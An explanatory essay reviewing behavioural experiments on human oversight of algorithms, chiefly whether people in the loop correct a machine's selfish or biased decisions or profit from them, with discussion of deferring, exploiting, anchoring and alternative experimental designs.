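# Do people correct unethical decisions by algorithms, or profit from them?

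## What is a human in the loop expected to correct?

Human oversight of algorithms means giving a person the chance to check an algorithm's decisions and step in when they are bad. For example, a bank might use software to score loan applications and mark some for refusal. One applicant has a steady income and no debts, but lives in a district where the bank has refused most applicants in the past and where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The software learned from the bank's past decisions, so it marks the application for refusal. A lending officer sees the mark before the bank writes to the applicant.

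The lending officer is a *human in the loop*, a person who can approve, change or reject an algorithm's decision before it takes effect. Such people, here called *overseers*, may be caseworkers, radiologists or judges. *Machine* means any algorithm or AI system that decides or recommends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the human in the loop from a human *on* the loop, who monitors a running system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human *over* the loop, who sets its objectives and reviews overall results. The lending officer can stop this one refusal, while a manager over the loop would probably see it months later, as part of a percentage. Checking every case is slow, and overseers with heavy caseloads tend to start approving decisions without really checking them.

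*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which a person is assigned to monitor a system and intervene when judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the officer's presence at the screen does not by itself make oversight effective.

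Most writing on the subject casts the human as the *corrective*, who restrains or repairs the algorithm's decisions. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, question this assumption. In their example, an employment agency picks an algorithm to bring unemployment down. The algorithm predicts each job seeker's chances and recommends support, such as a funded course, and a caseworker makes the final choice. If nothing constrains the caseworkers, they can follow any policy they like, so the agency has no control over what the arrangement achieves. Caseworkers may draw on knowledge that the algorithm lacks, or on prejudice. An overseer who can repair a bad decision can also spoil a good one, or keep a bad one that suits them.

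An overseer's *stake* is what they personally gain or lose from the decision under review, and it determines which outcome suits them. A lending officer whose bonus rises when few borrowers default has a stake in each refusal, while an officer on a flat salary has almost none. The 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl centred on such a stake, and people who could correct a machine's selfish decision tended to profit from it instead.

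### Taking, discriminating and lying

Behavioural researchers usually call an act unethical when it harms others and is either illegal or unacceptable to the wider community. This definition covers many kinds of behaviour, but the experiments on people and machines test only a few.

In some experiments, the machine takes money from one participant and gives it to another, often the overseer. In others it discriminates, treating people worse because of ethnicity, gender or another trait that should not count, as the bank's software does through the applicant's address. Discrimination is harder to see than taking, because one refusal proves little and the pattern shows only across many cases. The overseer also often gains nothing from it. Experiments on dishonesty commonly have a participant roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. A machine may recommend lying or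 report the false number for the participant. The extra money usually comes from the experimenter's budget, which makes lying easier than if it came from another participant.

A result about one kind of wrong can't be assumed to apply to others. Someone who fails to notice a biased score may still return money that a machine took from a stranger, and someone who notices the bias may keep the money.

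### What correction requires

To correct the bank's decision, the officer has to notice that something is wrong with it, want to fix it, and have the power to do so. These three requirements condense an analysis by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they hold that overseers are effective if and only if they have epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), fitting intentions, causal power and self-control. Power in the everyday sense, the officer's third requirement, includes both causal power and self-control.

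To notice a problem, the overseer needs a working idea of what the system does, where it tends to go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would do. Sometimes the overseer also needs social knowledge. For example, an officer who doesn't know who lives in the applicant's district cannot see that the address stands in for ethnicity. This knowledge can be incomplete, as long as it is enough for the job.

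An overseer may lack the power to intervene even when there is a stop button. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as power, such as a button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. They add self-control as a requirement because a person may have a working button and still be unable to use it in time, for instance when watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The requirements also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment built around a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Gaube and colleagues are most worried by designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, because such designs create an illusion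 of control.

An overseer must also want to correct the wrong. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has knowledge, power and self-control, and uses them to do harm. On their account, those three conditions make someone morally responsible, but an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. An overseer who sees a wrong and could stop it, but lets it stand for profit, is therefore fully responsible yet useless as a safeguard. A clearer interface will not help much with such a person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study aimed at interface designers, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though it suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more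 likely.

### Exploiting and deferring

Suppose two lending officers each approve an algorithm's biased refusal of a loan. One was tired, skimmed the file and trusted the score. The other noticed the bias but kept quiet, because an applicant who is refused can't default and reduce the officer's bonus. The bank's records would look identical in both cases.

The tired officer *defers*, which means accepting a machine's decision through trust, inattention or low effort, without gaining from it. The officer with the bonus *exploits*, which means letting a machine's unethical decision stand, or going along with it, in order to gain something. Much of the older research on automation is about deferring, under the name automation bias, the habit of using a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely as machines improve,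 since it is rational to spend attention elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right.

Deferring and exploiting need different remedies. For deferring, Sterz and colleagues discuss training that exposes overseers to deliberate errors, and procedures that have them judge a case on their own before they see the machine's answer. Neither does much about exploiting, since better-trained overseers may spot the profitable errors faster. The remedy for exploiting has to remove the overseer's stake in the outcome or give the review to someone who does not share it. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also keep the selection fair. These duties conflict if fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. Having to justify their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but if only overrides require a report, overseers may let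 a wrong output pass to avoid writing one.

Researchers can distinguish self-interest from fatigue or trust in the machine by changing what people stand to gain while keeping the machine's decision the same. If people correct an error less often when they profit from it, fatigue and trust are poor explanations. But self-interest can also lead to inattention. An officer may avoid looking closely at a file because doing so would make them uncomfortable about taking a bonus. Economists call the ambiguity that lets people act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves *moral wiggle room*.

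### When the machine informs or restrains the human

In other settings, a machine-learning model informs a person, who makes the final decision. Green and Chen called this *algorithm in the loop* in their 2019 paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. For example, a judge may read a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, or a loan officer may consult a credit model.

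Green and Chen proposed three principles for making decisions with an algorithm's help. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm are each performing, and rely on it accordingly. And they should respond to it in the same way whatever the race or gender of the person concerned. Improving the model cannot guarantee that people follow the last principle, because a judge can still read the same score more harshly for a Black defendant than for a white one.

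In practice the two arrangements overlap. Tschiatschek and colleagues call their caseworker a human in the loop, even though the caseworker has the final say over a recommendation, which fits Green and Chen's term. The labels differ mostly in which party others expect to catch the mistakes. Besides informing a person, a machine can correct them by warning them, blocking a choice or limiting how far they may go. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl argued for this version after seeing what the overseers in their study did.

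A machine may equally well make the human behave worse. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in a 2021 review of the behavioural evidence, distinguished four roles in which it could do so:

| Role of the machine | How it may affect conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role model | People see what it does and imitate it | Traders copy a manipulative trading algorithm |
| Advisor | It recommends an unethical act | A sales tool suggests misleading a customer |
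| Partner | Person and machine do wrong together and share the result | A student and a text generator produce a fake essay |
| Delegate | The person hands over a task and the machine does the wrong | A seller's pricing software colludes with a rival's |

A machine influences what people do themselves when it acts as a role model or advisor. When it acts as a partner or delegate, it lets them benefit from wrongdoing while feeling less guilt. The three reviewers worried most about delegates, which make decisions on a person's behalf. Someone who gives the software only a goal, such as "raise profits", need never learn how it reached that goal. The reviewers had little direct evidence in 2021, and they called much of their discussion of partners speculative.

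The four roles describe the machine's part, so they don't include the overseer. Legal scholars have drawn up a separate list of roles for the human. But an overseer who stands to profit from the machine's decision is in much the same position as someone with a machine partner or delegate, because the machine has already acted unethically and the person profits by doing nothing.

### The dictator game

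Much of the evidence on taking comes from *incentivised experiments*, in which choices change the real payments of participants or others. Real payments are used because people lose no money by merely saying that they would return a stranger's money. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* that economists treat deceiving participants as malpractice, whereas psychologists more often weigh its costs against its benefits. Under the economists' rule, a participant who reads that a choice will cost another person two euros can trust that it will.

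The simplest of these experiments is the *dictator game*. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) describes the usual form. The experimenter pairs two people at random and gives one of them, the dictator, a sum *E* to divide. The dictator anonymously gives the recipient an amount *x*, which the recipient can only accept, and keeps *E* − *x*. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing. Many people do give something, and for years researchers took these gifts as a sign of altruism.

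A small change to the rules casts doubt on that reading. *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) reports an experiment with students in Brno in 2021 and 2022. Dictators started with €15 and recipients with €5. When dictators could only give, 64% of them gave something, and recipients gained about €1.27 on average. When dictators could also take up to €3, 42% gave something, and recipients lost about €0.24 on average. The groups were small, at 33 and 38 dictators, and the drop in the share of givers was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057), but it agrees with several earlier studies. The share of dictators who chose the most selfish option available was similar in both versions, at 36% when they could only give and 32% when they could also take. However, the dictators' beliefs about what recipients expected from them changed from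 a modest gift to a modest loss.

When a machine in an experiment takes from a third person, its overseer also has the option to take, and that option alone may change what seems acceptable. To attribute the overseer's behavior to the machine, the experimenter needs a comparison group with the same options but no machine.

The game is useful for comparisons of that sort. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that if two groups play under conditions that differ in only one element, the difference between their average choices shows the effect of that element. The game does not provide a general measure of a person's altruism, partly because researchers have never settled what exactly it would be measuring.

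*On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared people's play in several such games with their conduct outside the laboratory and found that the games explained that conduct poorly. In the earlier studies it reviewed, the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14, which means that behaviour in the laboratory accounted for about 2% of the variation between people in the field. More recently, Binder and colleagues found a correlation that was higher but still weak, 0.27, between sharing in the dictator game and the help that people say they give in daily life.

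Realism can make laboratory games better at predicting some behaviour outside the lab. When Wang and Navarro-Martinez gave players in a dictator game a recipient in real need, money they had earned and a face-to-face meeting, the game became far better at predicting whether they would later give to a charity collector on campus, but no better at predicting their interest in volunteering. So if half the overseers in a laboratory keep what a machine took for them, it doesn't follow that half of all lending officers would do the same. But if the share drops sharply once the experimenter removes the overseers' stake in the outcome, that is evidence that the stake influenced their decisions, at least in that setting.

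## What happened when people corrected a machine and a machine corrected people?

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, *Computers in Human Behavior*, January 2023) reports online experiments with two arrangements. In one, a participant took money from another person, and a machine could hold the participant back. In the other, a machine took the money on the participant's behalf, and the participant could hold the machine back.

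*AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a set of slides from a September 2023 seminar by Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, quotes two arguments for having people and machines decide together. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines describe human oversight as a way to keep AI systems from undermining human autonomy or doing other harm. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn told a German newspaper in 2018 that systems that assist soldiers in war seemed less problematic to her than systems that kill autonomously. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel wanted to know how deciding together with a machine affects people's behaviour.

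### The power-to-take game

Participants played a *power-to-take game*. Player A has 10 units of money, and Player B requests an amount *x* of it. B receives *x* and A keeps 10 − *x*. The game resembles a dictator game in reverse, because B decides how much of A's money to take rather than how much of a windfall to give away.

To add a corrective, the researchers had a second party make a request *y*. This was either a machine or a third participant, Player C. The lower of the two requests counts:

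B receives min(*x*, *y*), and A keeps 10 − min(*x*, *y*).

Either party can therefore reduce A's loss, but neither can raise it above the other's request. B always collects the money A loses. A and B divide all 10 units, so C and the machine get none.

Suppose the machine goes first and requests 9, and B sees this before choosing *x*. Three possible responses have these results:

| B's request | B receives | A keeps | Correction |
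|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The correction is the amount B saves A, compared with what the machine alone would have taken. It equals max(0, *y* − *x*), so if the machine's number is 9 and B requests 5, the correction is 9 − 5 = 4. A request of 9 or more doesn't change anyone's payment, because the lower of the two numbers applies.

In this position, B has most of what an overseer needs. The problem is easy to notice, because B can see that the machine has requested nine-tenths of a stranger's money. B can also fix it completely, since a request of 0 returns everything to A. But B may not want to, because every unit saved for A costs B one unit.

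Unlike most real overseers, B cannot make a good decision worse. B cannot take more than the amount in the machine's request, so A never ends up worse off than with the machine alone.

### The four treatments

The slides set out four versions of the game, or treatments:

| Treatment | Order of requests | What B knows about the other request | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | B only | There is none | None |
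| Human with machine corrective | B and machine at the same time | Nothing | Machine |
| Human with human corrective | B and C at the same time | Nothing | Player C |
| Machine first | Machine, then B | The exact amount | B |

The human-alone treatment is the comparison group without a machine. It shows how much people take when they can take whatever they like and nobody else is involved.

The second and third treatments differ only in whether a person or a machine can cut B's request. In both, B chooses without knowing whether the other party will cut it. If B asks for 7 and the other party asks for 4, B gets 4. If the other party asks for 8, B gets 7. A difference in B's requests between the treatments would show that people behave differently when a machine rather than a person may restrain them.

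Player C's requests are interesting because C is an overseer with no share in the money. But C had to choose *y* without seeing *x*, so C could set a general limit on what B might take but could not react to a particular greedy request. The results on the slides cover only B's requests.

In the machine-first treatment, the machine makes the original decision and B reviews it. This treatment is closest to the human in the loop that most guidelines describe.

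### B asked for more after seeing the machine's request

Krügel and colleagues found that B made similar requests whether the corrective was a machine or another person. But when B was the corrective and knew that the machine would not restrain the request, B asked for more. The researchers conclude that people take advantage of a machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them, "turning into partners in crime".

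The abstract and the written summary on the slides give only the direction of these results. They omit the sample sizes, average requests and statistical tests, as well as how the machine arrived at its requests and what the instructions told participants about it. They support the claim that B asked for more, but no estimate of how much more. "Similar" could also cover a modest difference that the experiment was too small to detect.

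A B who cares only about money can ask for 10 in every treatment, because asking for more never reduces min(*x*, *y*). Seeing the machine's request cannot raise a request that is already at the maximum, so the increase must have come from people who would have asked for less than 10 on their own.

Suppose B has a preferred amount to take, *t*, and likes outcomes better the closer they are to it. B might think that 5 is fair, or that 6 is the most they could take without feeling bad. Alone, B asks for *t*. Asking for *t* is still the best choice with an unseen corrective, because B gets *t* if *y* is higher, and if *y* is lower, B gets *y* and no other request could have brought B closer to *t*. So people with stable preferences should ask for the same amount in the first three treatments, which fits the finding that a machine corrective made no difference.

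Players who would take *t* alone should also request *t* in the machine-first treatment when the machine has requested more. For example, a player who would take 5 alone has no reason to take 9 because a machine requested 9. If these players did raise their requests, something about seeing the machine's request changed how much they were willing to take.

But a higher average request does not always mean that A lost more. Suppose the machine's request is 3 and B would have taken 5 alone. B can now type 5 or 10, and A keeps 7 either way. If some participants typed 10 because it made no difference, the average request would rise while A's payment stayed the same. A better measure is how much A lost, or how often B requested less than the machine. How much this matters depends on how often the machine's request was low. The paper refers to "bad decisions by machines", so some of the machine's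 requests were presumably high.

Whether B's oversight helps A also depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, people alone ask for 6 on average, the machine asks for 9, and people who have seen the 9 ask for 7.5. A would then keep 4 with a person alone, 1 with the machine alone and 2.5 with the machine and its overseer. The overseers behave worse than people who decide alone, but they still leave A with 1.5 units more than the machine alone would. On the slides, the researchers call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". That would be literally true of this game only if B left the machine's requests almost untouched, and the finding that B asked for more than people did alone isn't enough to show this.

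An average of 7.5 could come from every overseer asking for 7.5, or from half asking for 6 and half for 9. In the second case, half of the overseers would be behaving exactly as they would have alone, and a bank or public agency would have good reason to find out which ones.

### Role, order and information changed together

In the machine-first treatment, B was the corrective, chose second, and saw the other request, unlike in the treatments where B had a corrective. Any of these differences could have affected what B asked for.

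People who learn that they are the last check on a decision may feel more responsible for it, or less responsible because someone else started it. Moving second might matter even without new information, because B would know that the machine's request was already fixed. If B sees a request of 9, B also knows exactly how much there is to gain by staying silent. The experimenter could find out which of these changes mattered by letting the machine go first, calling B the corrective, and keeping *y* hidden. If B's requests then fell back to the level of people deciding alone, the effect would come from seeing *y*.

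If seeing the machine's 9 makes B ask for more than people do in the human-alone treatment, certainty about the payment cannot be the whole reason. With an unseen corrective, a high request may come to nothing, so B may prefer not to look greedy for no gain. Seeing the 9 removes that uncertainty, but people who decide alone don't face it either, since they receive whatever they ask for.

A more serious gap is that none of the four treatments had a person correct another person's visible request. Suppose Player C had openly asked for 9 before B chose *x*. If B had gone along with C as readily as with the machine, the experiment would have shown that people follow a greedy first mover of any kind. The finding would still matter for human oversight, because overseers would still be failing to correct machines. But it would give no reason to think that machines make people behave worse than other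 people do. Researchers have made that comparison in other games.

An earlier experiment, reported in O'Garra and Sisco's (2020) *The effect of anchors and social information on behaviour*, hints at what would have happened. Online participants played a dictator game in groups of eight. Four of them received $2 each and could share it with the other four. One of the four dictators gave first, and the other three would then learn how much. Before they did, each of the second movers (324 across all groups) stated what they would give in response to each of six possible first gifts, from nothing to $1.

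About 5% of the second movers gave more when the first mover gave less. O'Garra and Sisco call them compensators, and they come closest to correcting another person's selfishness. Around 15% gave more when the first mover gave more. Whatever the first mover did, 43% gave almost nothing and 25% gave something. Very few people made up for a stingy human, although doing so was harder than in the power-to-take game. A second mover could add to a small gift but not undo the first mover's choice, and might have hoped that the other second movers would step in.

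An experimenter could measure the effect of the machine directly by showing B the same number under two labels, one saying that it came from a machine and the other that it came from a person. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used this idea in an online prediction task with 292 participants. According to their summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), the human estimates came from US residents who had done the task in an earlier study. The researchers picked estimates that closely matched a statistical model's, so participants could receive almost the same recommendation for each profile from either source.

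*Putting a Human in the Loop* reports that participants adjusted an algorithm's recommendations by less than another person's. They were also less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. This looks like deference, because there was no victim whose loss they could profit from. Overseers may also leave a machine's greedy request alone more often than a person's, but we can't tell from a prediction task. Participants also chose which source to use, so those who received the algorithm's estimates may have trusted algorithms more to begin with. In the power-to-take game, the experimenter would need to assign the labels at random to avoid this.

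### Exploitation, anchoring or a norm

Krügel and colleagues interpret the result as exploitation, meaning that B understands the machine's demand is too high but lets it stand because B gets the money. Greed alone would not explain why B asks for more than people who decide alone, since they can take just as much. The machine must also make taking feel more acceptable. Someone who would be ashamed to demand 9 units from a stranger may find it easier not to object to a machine's demand for them.

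This would be an odd form of moral wiggle room, because B knows what the machine asked for and what each possible response would do to A. B can be vague only about who took from A. Yet under the rule of the game, B is fully responsible for the last few units, since A would have kept them if B had asked for less.

A second possibility is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first number they see. In the machine-first treatment, B always saw the machine's number first. B might start from the machine's 9, feel that it is too high, and come down to 7 without deciding to profit from the machine. Uhl describes a similar effect in an article about medical AI by bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation. He says that people who form a judgement before seeing a system's recommendation set their own anchor and are more critical of the recommendation.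 People who see the recommendation first are likely to think that they would have decided the same way.

The dictator game by O'Garra and Sisco provides some evidence that anchoring can affect sharing. They showed second movers the first mover's six possible gifts one at a time in random order, which let them separate the effect of the first number people saw from that of the gift they were responding to. Second movers who started with an amount below 50 cents gave about 9 cents less on average than those who started with 50 cents or more, while a one-dollar increase in the first mover's gift raised second movers' gifts by only about 5 cents. Of those who started with a low number, 50% were selfish throughout, compared with 36% of those who started with a high one.

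Each anchor, however, was a gift that another player might make, not just a number. O'Garra and Sisco acknowledge that the first amount may have changed how people saw the situation. They also cite a 2014 dictator game in which numbers based on the players' ages had no effect on giving.

Another experiment makes anchoring look less likely as an explanation for B's behaviour. Hysenbelli, Rubaltelli and Rumiati (*Others' opinions count, but not all of them*, 2013) told some participants that other people's average donations to charity were high, told others that they were low, and gave a third group no figure. The high figure led to larger donations than the low one, but people who saw the low figure were willing to give about as much as people who saw none. A greedy request by a machine is more like the low figure, which did not make people less generous in this study.

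In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) tested how people act after a machine predicts their behaviour. They trained a model on roughly 15,700 past dictator-game decisions. From details such as age, gender and income, the model predicted whether a participant would give at most a quarter of a £2 endowment, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Among 754 participants, those who knew they would not get a prediction gave 35.8% on average, while those who received one directly from the model gave 31.5%.

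In a third group, a person who had tried out the model decided whether participants would see their predictions. When that person decided against it, participants gave only about 29%. They had no number to anchor on, so something else must have lowered their giving. Gorny and colleagues suspected reactance, an urge to assert one's freedom when it seems threatened. Reactance would not easily explain the power-to-take result, because a B who wanted to defy the machine could ask for less. But the experiment does show that a machine can make people less generous even when it takes nothing on their behalf and they have no one else to blame.

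The third reading is that B treats the machine's request as a *norm*, a sign of what people ordinarily do or approve of. Participants in an unfamiliar online game may not know how much it is normal to take, so if the machine requests 9, they may conclude that high requests are part of the game. That would be quite reasonable if the instructions said the machine had learned from earlier players, but less so if they said the researchers had picked the numbers arbitrarily. The plausibility of this reading therefore depends partly on what participants believed about the machine.

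People seem to need little persuasion to adopt a machine's view on a moral question. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a later study by the same team, found that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people as much without reasons as with them. Requests in the power-to-take game also come without reasons. The finding may not carry over to the game, though, because the dilemma has no obvious answer, whereas most people can tell that taking nine-tenths of a stranger's money is unkind.

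It can be hard to tell whether a person believes a high request is normal or is exploiting it, because someone who stands to gain from a high request has a motive to believe it is normal. The belief is sincere, but the person would have been slower to accept the machine's request as normal if it had been 1.

### Treatments that would separate the readings

Certain changes to the game would lead the three readings to predict different behaviour. The table below shows how each reading predicts the number would affect B's request, compared with a group that plays the same version without seeing a number.

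| Change to the machine-first treatment | Exploitation | Anchoring | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money taken from A goes back to the researchers, and B earns a fixed wage | No increase | Increase | Increase |
| B sees a high number that has nothing to do with the game, such as a seat number | No increase | Increase | No increase |
| The machine suggests 2, but B is free to take more | No decrease | Decrease | Decrease |
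| B chooses first, then sees the machine's 9 and may revise | Increase | Little change | Increase |

The first change removes B's stake. People with no stake would probably ask for less even without a machine, so this test needs its own comparison group without a machine. If the machine's 9 still raised requests, profit could not be the reason. The second change tests for pure anchoring. The third tests whether B follows the machine in both directions or only when B profits from it.

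The fourth change works roughly as Uhl describes for doctors. Once people have settled on their own number, a later one should anchor them less. They would still have an opportunity to profit and any information about what is normal.

Experimenters could also ask about norms directly. Gorny and colleagues had participants rate how appropriate society would find giving various shares, from "totally inappropriate" to "totally appropriate". In the power-to-take game, researchers could ask people who aren't playing, and so have nothing to gain, to rate a request of 9, after telling only half of them what the machine had asked for. If that half rated 9 as more appropriate than the others did, the machine's request would be working as a norm. Exploitation would become more plausible if both halves gave similar ratings but players still asked for more after seeing the machine's request.

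Finally, each B could state a request for every amount the machine might request, as O'Garra and Sisco's second movers did for each possible gift. A person with a stable preferred amount of 5 would request 5 whenever the machine requested more than 5. Someone who always followed the machine would request 6 when it requested 6 and 9 when it requested 9. The answers would show how many overseers correct the machine, how many follow it and at what amount they start to object. But answering a long series of questions may make people more consistent than they would be in a single decision.

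### The case for letting the machine correct

Krügel and colleagues conclude that it may be better for the human to decide and the machine to correct, because B's requests did not change when a machine could restrain them. People who know that a machine will catch excessive requests might stop restraining themselves, much as a driver may pay less attention in a car that brakes on its own. If B had reacted this way, some of the machine's corrections would only have undone harm caused by its presence.

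Since B did not ask for more, A keeps whatever the machine cuts. The amount is max(0, *x* − *y*), the same formula as before with the roles swapped. If B asks for 6 and the machine cuts this to 4, A keeps 6 units instead of 4.

However, the benefit depends on how much the machine requests. A machine that requests 9 would be a nearly useless corrective, because it would only reduce requests above 9. The reversal helps only if the machine is fairer than the person, but the worry about the machine-first arrangement is that the machine is less fair, and changing its role would not fix that. Supporters of the reversal could reply that a limit is easier to build than a good decision-maker. A bank may be unable to write software that judges every loan application fairly, but it could write a check that blocks any refusal if the applicant would have been approved with a different address. Other experiments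 would need to test whether machine correctives work this well in practice.

A simpler explanation for why the reversed arrangement did better is that B chose without seeing the machine's request. The rule min(*x*, *y*) treats both requests alike, so if B asks for 6 and the machine asks for 9, A keeps 4 regardless of which of them is the corrective. Exchanging the roles can therefore help A only by changing the requests, and B's request was lower when B had not seen the machine's. Perhaps B can remain the corrective, as long as B chooses before seeing the machine's request. The four treatments can't separate the effect of exchanging the roles from the effect of hiding the request, because B never corrected a machine without seeing its request.

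Under the second remedy, the lending officer would record a decision on each application before seeing the algorithm's mark, and the bank would apply whichever decision is better for the applicant. Overseers who first judge a case on their own are also less likely to defer. But the officer would have to be unable to change that decision later. Otherwise, an officer who saw that the algorithm had refused an applicant could again go along with the refusal to protect the bonus.

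## Do people behave worse because the partner is a machine?

People in the power-to-take game asked for more of a stranger's money after seeing a machine's request, but they might have done the same after seeing a person's. To test whether it matters that the partner is a machine, researchers have compared people who share a decision with a machine to people who share it with another human.

### Sharing a selfish choice

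*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) starts from evidence that people act more selfishly when they decide with others. In a 2007 dictator game by Dana, Weber and Kuang, 26% of people chose a selfish split when they decided alone, compared with 65% when they decided in pairs. A pair's selfish split took effect only if both members chose it, so either member could guarantee a fair split. Sharing the decision seems to let people feel only partly responsible for the result, or tell themselves that they are doing their partner a favour.

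Kirchkamp and Strobel expected a machine partner to provide a weaker excuse than a human one, because a computer has no free will or feelings and so can't share the blame. They tested this in Jena in 2016 with 399 participants, mostly students. Player X chose between Option A, which gave X €12 and a recipient €2, and Option B, which gave each of them €10.

Some X players decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person, Y, who received the same amount as X. A took effect only if both chose it. In a third treatment, a computer chose in Y's place, but Y still received the money. The computer chose A as often as people in earlier human pairs had, and participants knew this. As in the power-to-take game, one fair-minded party could protect the recipient. However, X had to choose without seeing the partner's decision, so nobody could see an unfair choice and then correct it.

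People chose selfishly most often with a human partner, less often with a computer and least often alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Kirchkamp and Strobel plotted the shares on a scale from 30% to 60% without printing exact figures. With about 61 people deciding in each treatment, two shares near 50% would have to differ by around 18 percentage points to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't clearly reproduce the effect of deciding with another person rather than alone. Still, the results give no sign that a machine partner makes people more selfish than a human one does.

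The deciders also rated their responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100 before they learned the outcome. The table shows the average differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Alone, compared with a human partner | Computer partner, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility if the selfish split took effect | 14.1 higher (7.6 to 20.5) | 2.4 lower (8.9 lower to 4.2 higher) |
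| Own guilt if the selfish split took effect | 5.0 higher (6.1 lower to 16.1 higher) | 0.9 higher (10.4 lower to 12.2 higher) |
| Responsibility for Y's payment | No Y in this treatment | 18.7 higher (6.6 to 30.8) |

People with a human partner felt about 14 points less responsible for a selfish outcome than people who decided alone. By subtraction, people with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible, so having a computer partner reduced responsibility at least as much as having a human one, contrary to the prediction. Guilt showed no clear difference, but the intervals are wide enough to include one of 10 points. Only responsibility for Y's payment was clearly higher with the computer, which makes sense because Y had no say in that treatment.

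Different expectations of the partners may have affected the comparison. People with a computer partner expected it to choose the selfish option less often than people with a human partner expected of theirs, even though they knew the computer copied human choices. About a third of the deciders in each group said such expectations had affected their own choice. Participants could not pick their partner, so the results don't cover people who hand a task to a machine to escape blame.

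*Intermediated Social Preferences* (Chen, 2018) found a small effect that did depend on the machine. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, typed out text, graded another worker's typing and proposed how to split a 50-cent bonus with that worker. In one group, two other people graded the same work, and one of the three proposals, chosen at random, would count. In another, an algorithm's split had a two-in-three chance of replacing the worker's own. In both groups, a worker's proposal had a one-in-three chance of counting.

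Workers who might lose their say to the algorithm offered about 2.8 cents less than workers whose own split was certain to count. Workers who might lose it to other people offered no less, and Chen suggests that thinking about fellow graders kept this group generous. The result is fragile, because the 2.8-cent difference was significant only at the 10% level in a regression, though a rank-based test found a difference at the 1% level. Workers also offered no less when an algorithm was certain to modify their split, which is hard to explain if a machine's involvement alone makes people meaner.

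### Taking advantage of the machine itself

The differences are much larger when the machine is the one that loses. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments in which people played games against either another person or an AI agent. The agents copied how humans had played the same games.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 60 cents for each player, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player either gives each player $1.40 or takes $2 and leaves the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75% repaid the trust when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent.

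In three other games, both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Chicken is similar, except that mutual betrayal leaves both with nothing, so a player earns more by betraying only if the other cooperates. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns the most by cooperating too.

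| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI agents as from humans, with no significant differences, but they were less willing to return it to the AI agents. Expecting machines to be selfish therefore doesn't explain this well, and neither does a wish to beat them. In the stag hunt, betraying a cooperative partner leaves that partner with nothing but also cuts the betrayer's own earnings from $2 to $1. Cooperation with machines was only slightly lower there, and the difference was not significant, so people seem to have treated machines worse mainly when they earned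 more by doing so.

Four of the remaining experiments repeated the trust and chicken games with different descriptions of the AI. In some versions, the AI's earnings went to an institution, but second players in the trust game still took advantage of the AI. In the ninth experiment, the partner had already taken a risk that could benefit only the participant. The participant then chose between giving each player $1 and taking $2 for themselves. With a human partner, 43% shared, compared with 22% with an AI partner. Those who took everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

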